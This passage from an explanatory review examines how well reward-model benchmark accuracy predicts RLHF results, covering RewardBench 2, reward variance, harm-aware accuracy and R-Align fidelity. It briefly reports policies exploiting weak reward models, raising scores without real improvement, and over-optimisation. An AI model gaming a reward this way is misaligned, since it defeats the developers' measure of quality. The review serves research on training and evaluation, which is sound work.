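| Eight matched to the policy | 55.5 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 51.2 to 53.8 |
| A ninth matched model | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
| Three matched but deliberately bad | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
| Two trained only on Skywork data | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |

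A "matched" reward model started from the same family of Tulu models as the policy, and its training data included the kind of prompts used in PPO. The team calls such models on-policy and the last two groups off-policy or out of distribution. The team trained the deliberately bad models on reversed preferences.

The eight matched reward models differed by up to 13 points on the benchmark, with no visible effect on the trained policies. The correlation between benchmark score and policy performance is about −0.2, and the lowest-scoring reward model of the eight produced the best policy. Accuracy clearly mattered at the bottom of the full range, where the worst reward model lowered the policy's average by 16 points, but further accuracy stopped helping once a reward model was reasonably good.

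Part of this plateau could come from how the team measured the result. They reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so a reward model that led to later over-optimisation would not be penalised. Most of the nine tests also have checkable answers, and a policy could become more pleasant to talk to without improving on them. Direct preference optimisation on the same Tulu data reached 60.3, which suggests that the limit may lie in the data or the policy rather than the reward models.

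Even in best-of-16, where results look much more predictable, the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones better than it ranks the good ones. Across 113 reward models of very widely varying quality, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the selected replies was 0.87. Among the eight matched models, it was only about 0.35.

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, was also the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 replies, but it was off-policy, and PPO with it raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. The mismatch between reward model and policy seems slight, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training. The team therefore advises developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own policy instead of downloading the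 reward model.

### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer one explanation of why accuracy can fail in reinforcement learning. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the speed of learning depends on how far apart they are. The relevant quantity is the variance of the scores over replies that the policy itself writes. For two replies $y$ and $y'$ drawn independently from the policy, it equals

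$$\text{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

Suppose a policy answers a prompt with reply A half of the time and with reply B the other half. It could also write a much worse reply, C, but almost never does. Two reward models both rank the replies correctly and use the same range of scores:

| Reward model | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Accuracy | Variance on the policy's replies |
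|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1 | −0.8 | −1 | 100% | 0.81 |
| Narrow | 1 | 0.8 | −1 | 100% | 0.01 |

In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each reply has an adjustable number, its logit, that determines its probability. The logit changes at a rate equal to the reply's probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score. For A, the rate is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 with the wide model and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 with the narrow one, so the policy learns to prefer A nine times as fast with the wide model. Most of the narrow model's score range separates C from the other replies, which doesn't help a policy that never writes C.

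With a KL penalty, the final policies differ as well. At $\beta = 0.5$, A ends up about 37 times as likely as B with the wide model and 1.5 times as likely with the narrow one. Best-of-N selects the same reply whichever model scores the candidates. GRPO would remove the difference in speed here because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores, but this also magnifies any noise when the scores are close.

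Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time the policy needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, and some related results cover only policies with a separate logit for every reply.

To test the theory, the team trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using the reward model ArmoRM as the true measure of quality. They trained five reward models on pairs that came in different proportions from the policy and from other chatbots. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's own scores together without changing their order, and put all the scores on a common scale:

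| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on other chatbots' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed version of ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

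The squeezed model improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement, while accuracy correlated negatively with it. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. In the first passes, training on an ordinary reward model even worked better than training on ArmoRM's unaltered scores. This advantage disappeared with longer training, because the improvement from an imperfect reward model levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

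The negative correlation for accuracy depends on the squeezed model, which no developer would build on purpose. Among the five ordinary models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own replies rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects there. It does show that the choice of test matters, because a developer who tested on other chatbots' replies, as leaderboards do, would have picked the model that scored 76.2%, which was the worst of the five at judging the policy's own replies.

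Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage in testing on the policy's own replies. This is compatible with Razin and colleagues' result. Wen and colleagues' reward models differed only in label noise, which should reduce accuracy on all replies alike, while Razin and colleagues' models were trained on different replies. Calibration, which also depends on the distances between scores, did not predict success in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The expected calibration error had a rank correlation of 0.17 with the outcome of best-of-N and 0.06 with that of PPO.

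Variance also depends on the policy. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from one policy to another. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance with every policy. Training with it raised the reward model's own scores the most, but the true quality of the replies did not rise correspondingly. High variance therefore helps a policy raise its scores faster, whether or not its replies get better. Low variance might also explain why the Tulu policy improved so little when trained with reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but this is a guess because *RewardBench 2* reports no variances.

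### Weighting errors by the harm they do

If some errors are harmless in reinforcement learning, as Shang and colleagues argue, a measure that ignores those errors should predict results better. Their harm-aware accuracy uses the policy's average score, $\bar{V}$, as a threshold. For a preferred reply $y^+$ and rejected replies $y^-_k$, it counts a test example as correct if

$$\max_k r(y^-_k) < \max\{r(y^+), \bar{V}\}.$$

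Suppose the policy's average score is 1.0 and the reward model gives the preferred reply 0.4 and the rejected reply 0.7. This counts as an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because both scores are below average and training will usually make both replies rarer. If the rejected reply scored 1.3, training would encourage it, and both measures would count an error. However, if the preferred reply in the first case is one of the best the policy could write, its score of 0.4 discourages a good reply, and harm-aware accuracy still doesn't count an error.

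Shang and colleagues trained four policies of one to three billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. They again used ArmoRM to measure true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted how much a policy improved better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less of the possible gain. Giving more weight to replies that the policy was likely to write did not help consistently. But no version of accuracy had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the improvement in the main experiment, and some of the correlations were negative. A developer therefore could not rely on harm-aware accuracy to choose between two reward models a few points apart.

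A related experiment shows how a policy can learn less from a reward that contains more information. The team trained a small Qwen3 policy to follow two formatting rules at once. One reward gave half a point for each rule followed, and the other gave a point only when the reply followed both. If the policy already followed one rule much more often than the other, the half points could lead it to learn only the easier rule, while it could learn both from the stricter reward. When the policy initially followed the two rules about equally often, both rewards tended to work.

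### R-Align: correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models can have a different weakness that benchmark accuracy does not reveal. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. It used each to train an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on prompts from Chatbot Arena. Rewards rose in both runs, but while the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, the quality of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

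The two reward models differed in the reasons they gave. In one of the paper's examples, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and the reward model picks the better reply for its bullet points rather than its sympathy. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to write bullet points. On HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on reasoning that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, so the measure may favour models that reason like Gemini, although the team checked Gemini's judgements against people's.

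Lai and colleagues define a fidelity score as the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reasoning are right. They also trained reward models to earn a reward only when both are right, a method they call R-Align, and compared these with models rewarded for the verdict alone. The table gives accuracy and fidelity on HelpSteer3, the trained policy's average on eight tests, and its result on MultiChallenge, the one test of these that consists of conversations:

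| Reward model | Accuracy | Fidelity | Policy's average | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 53.9 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 | 52.8 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 | 55.0 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 | 58.6 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 | 51.7 |
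| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 | 55.7 |

Across these six reward models and RRM-32B, the correlation with the policy's average was 0.37 for accuracy and 0.95 for fidelity. Results on the other two benchmarks were similar. The large advantage from checking the reasoning depends heavily on RRM-32B. Without it, the figures in the table give a correlation of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Accuracy predicted policy performance fairly well for the other six reward models, but it didn't predict the collapse of the policy trained with RRM-32B. Fidelity did, which may be its main value, since a collapsed policy does a developer far more harm than a slightly worse one.

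Among the same six reward models, both measures correlate only weakly with the policy's result on MultiChallenge, a test of conversation (about 0.15 for accuracy and 0.27 for fidelity). Every reward model improved that result by at least 8.8 points, but the best result came from Qwen3-14B, used as the reward model without further training. With six policies and one test, this could easily be chance.

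### When a small gain is likely to carry over

A gain of a few points is most likely to help in best-of-N, provided the candidates differ enough in quality. *RewardBench 2* deliberately used a fairly weak policy for its best-of-16 experiment. Stronger chatbots answered many of the test questions correctly in most of their 16 attempts, so the choice of reward model mattered less. The same reward model may therefore help less when a developer's chatbot is already good at the task.

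In reinforcement learning, a more accurate reward model improves the policy only if the old one is weak enough. In the *RewardBench 2* experiment, the benefit had disappeared by a score of about 50, on a test where guessing gets 25. The new reward model should also suit the policy at least as well as the old one, in its starting model, its training prompts and the spread of its scores on the policy's replies. Switching to a different family of models for a two-point gain could easily make the policy worse.

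The gain should also appear on the replies the policy will write as it improves. Wen and colleagues found that the most informative test pairs contrasted very good replies with middling ones for PPO, and middling replies with poor ones for best-of-N. PPO optimizes further than best-of-N, so the reward model has to distinguish between better replies, which Anthropic's experiments had shown to be harder. Rewording the test prompts weakened the link between accuracy and PPO results but had less effect for best-of-N.

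Improving a reward model's weakest areas seems to matter more than improving its average accuracy. When Frick and colleagues summarised each reward model by its accuracy on one of its worst categories of prompt, the correlation with users' votes rose to 0.80. The increase is small for a sample of nine reward models, but the proposed explanation is plausible: during training, a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

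A moderate KL penalty may also make the outcome easier to predict from the reward model's accuracy. In a separate series of PPO runs, Wen and colleagues found a rank correlation between accuracy and outcome of 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with a coefficient of 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.10. But the policy trained with the most accurate reward model tended to rank lower among the policies when there was a penalty, so the penalty did not make it safer to pick the most accurate model.

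These conditions are extrapolations when applied to dialogue, because none of the seven papers varied a reward model's accuracy at comparing whole conversations and then measured the resulting policies' conversations. To find out whether two extra points of accuracy will help a chatbot over ten turns, a developer still has to train or steer it with each reward model and have people talk to both versions.
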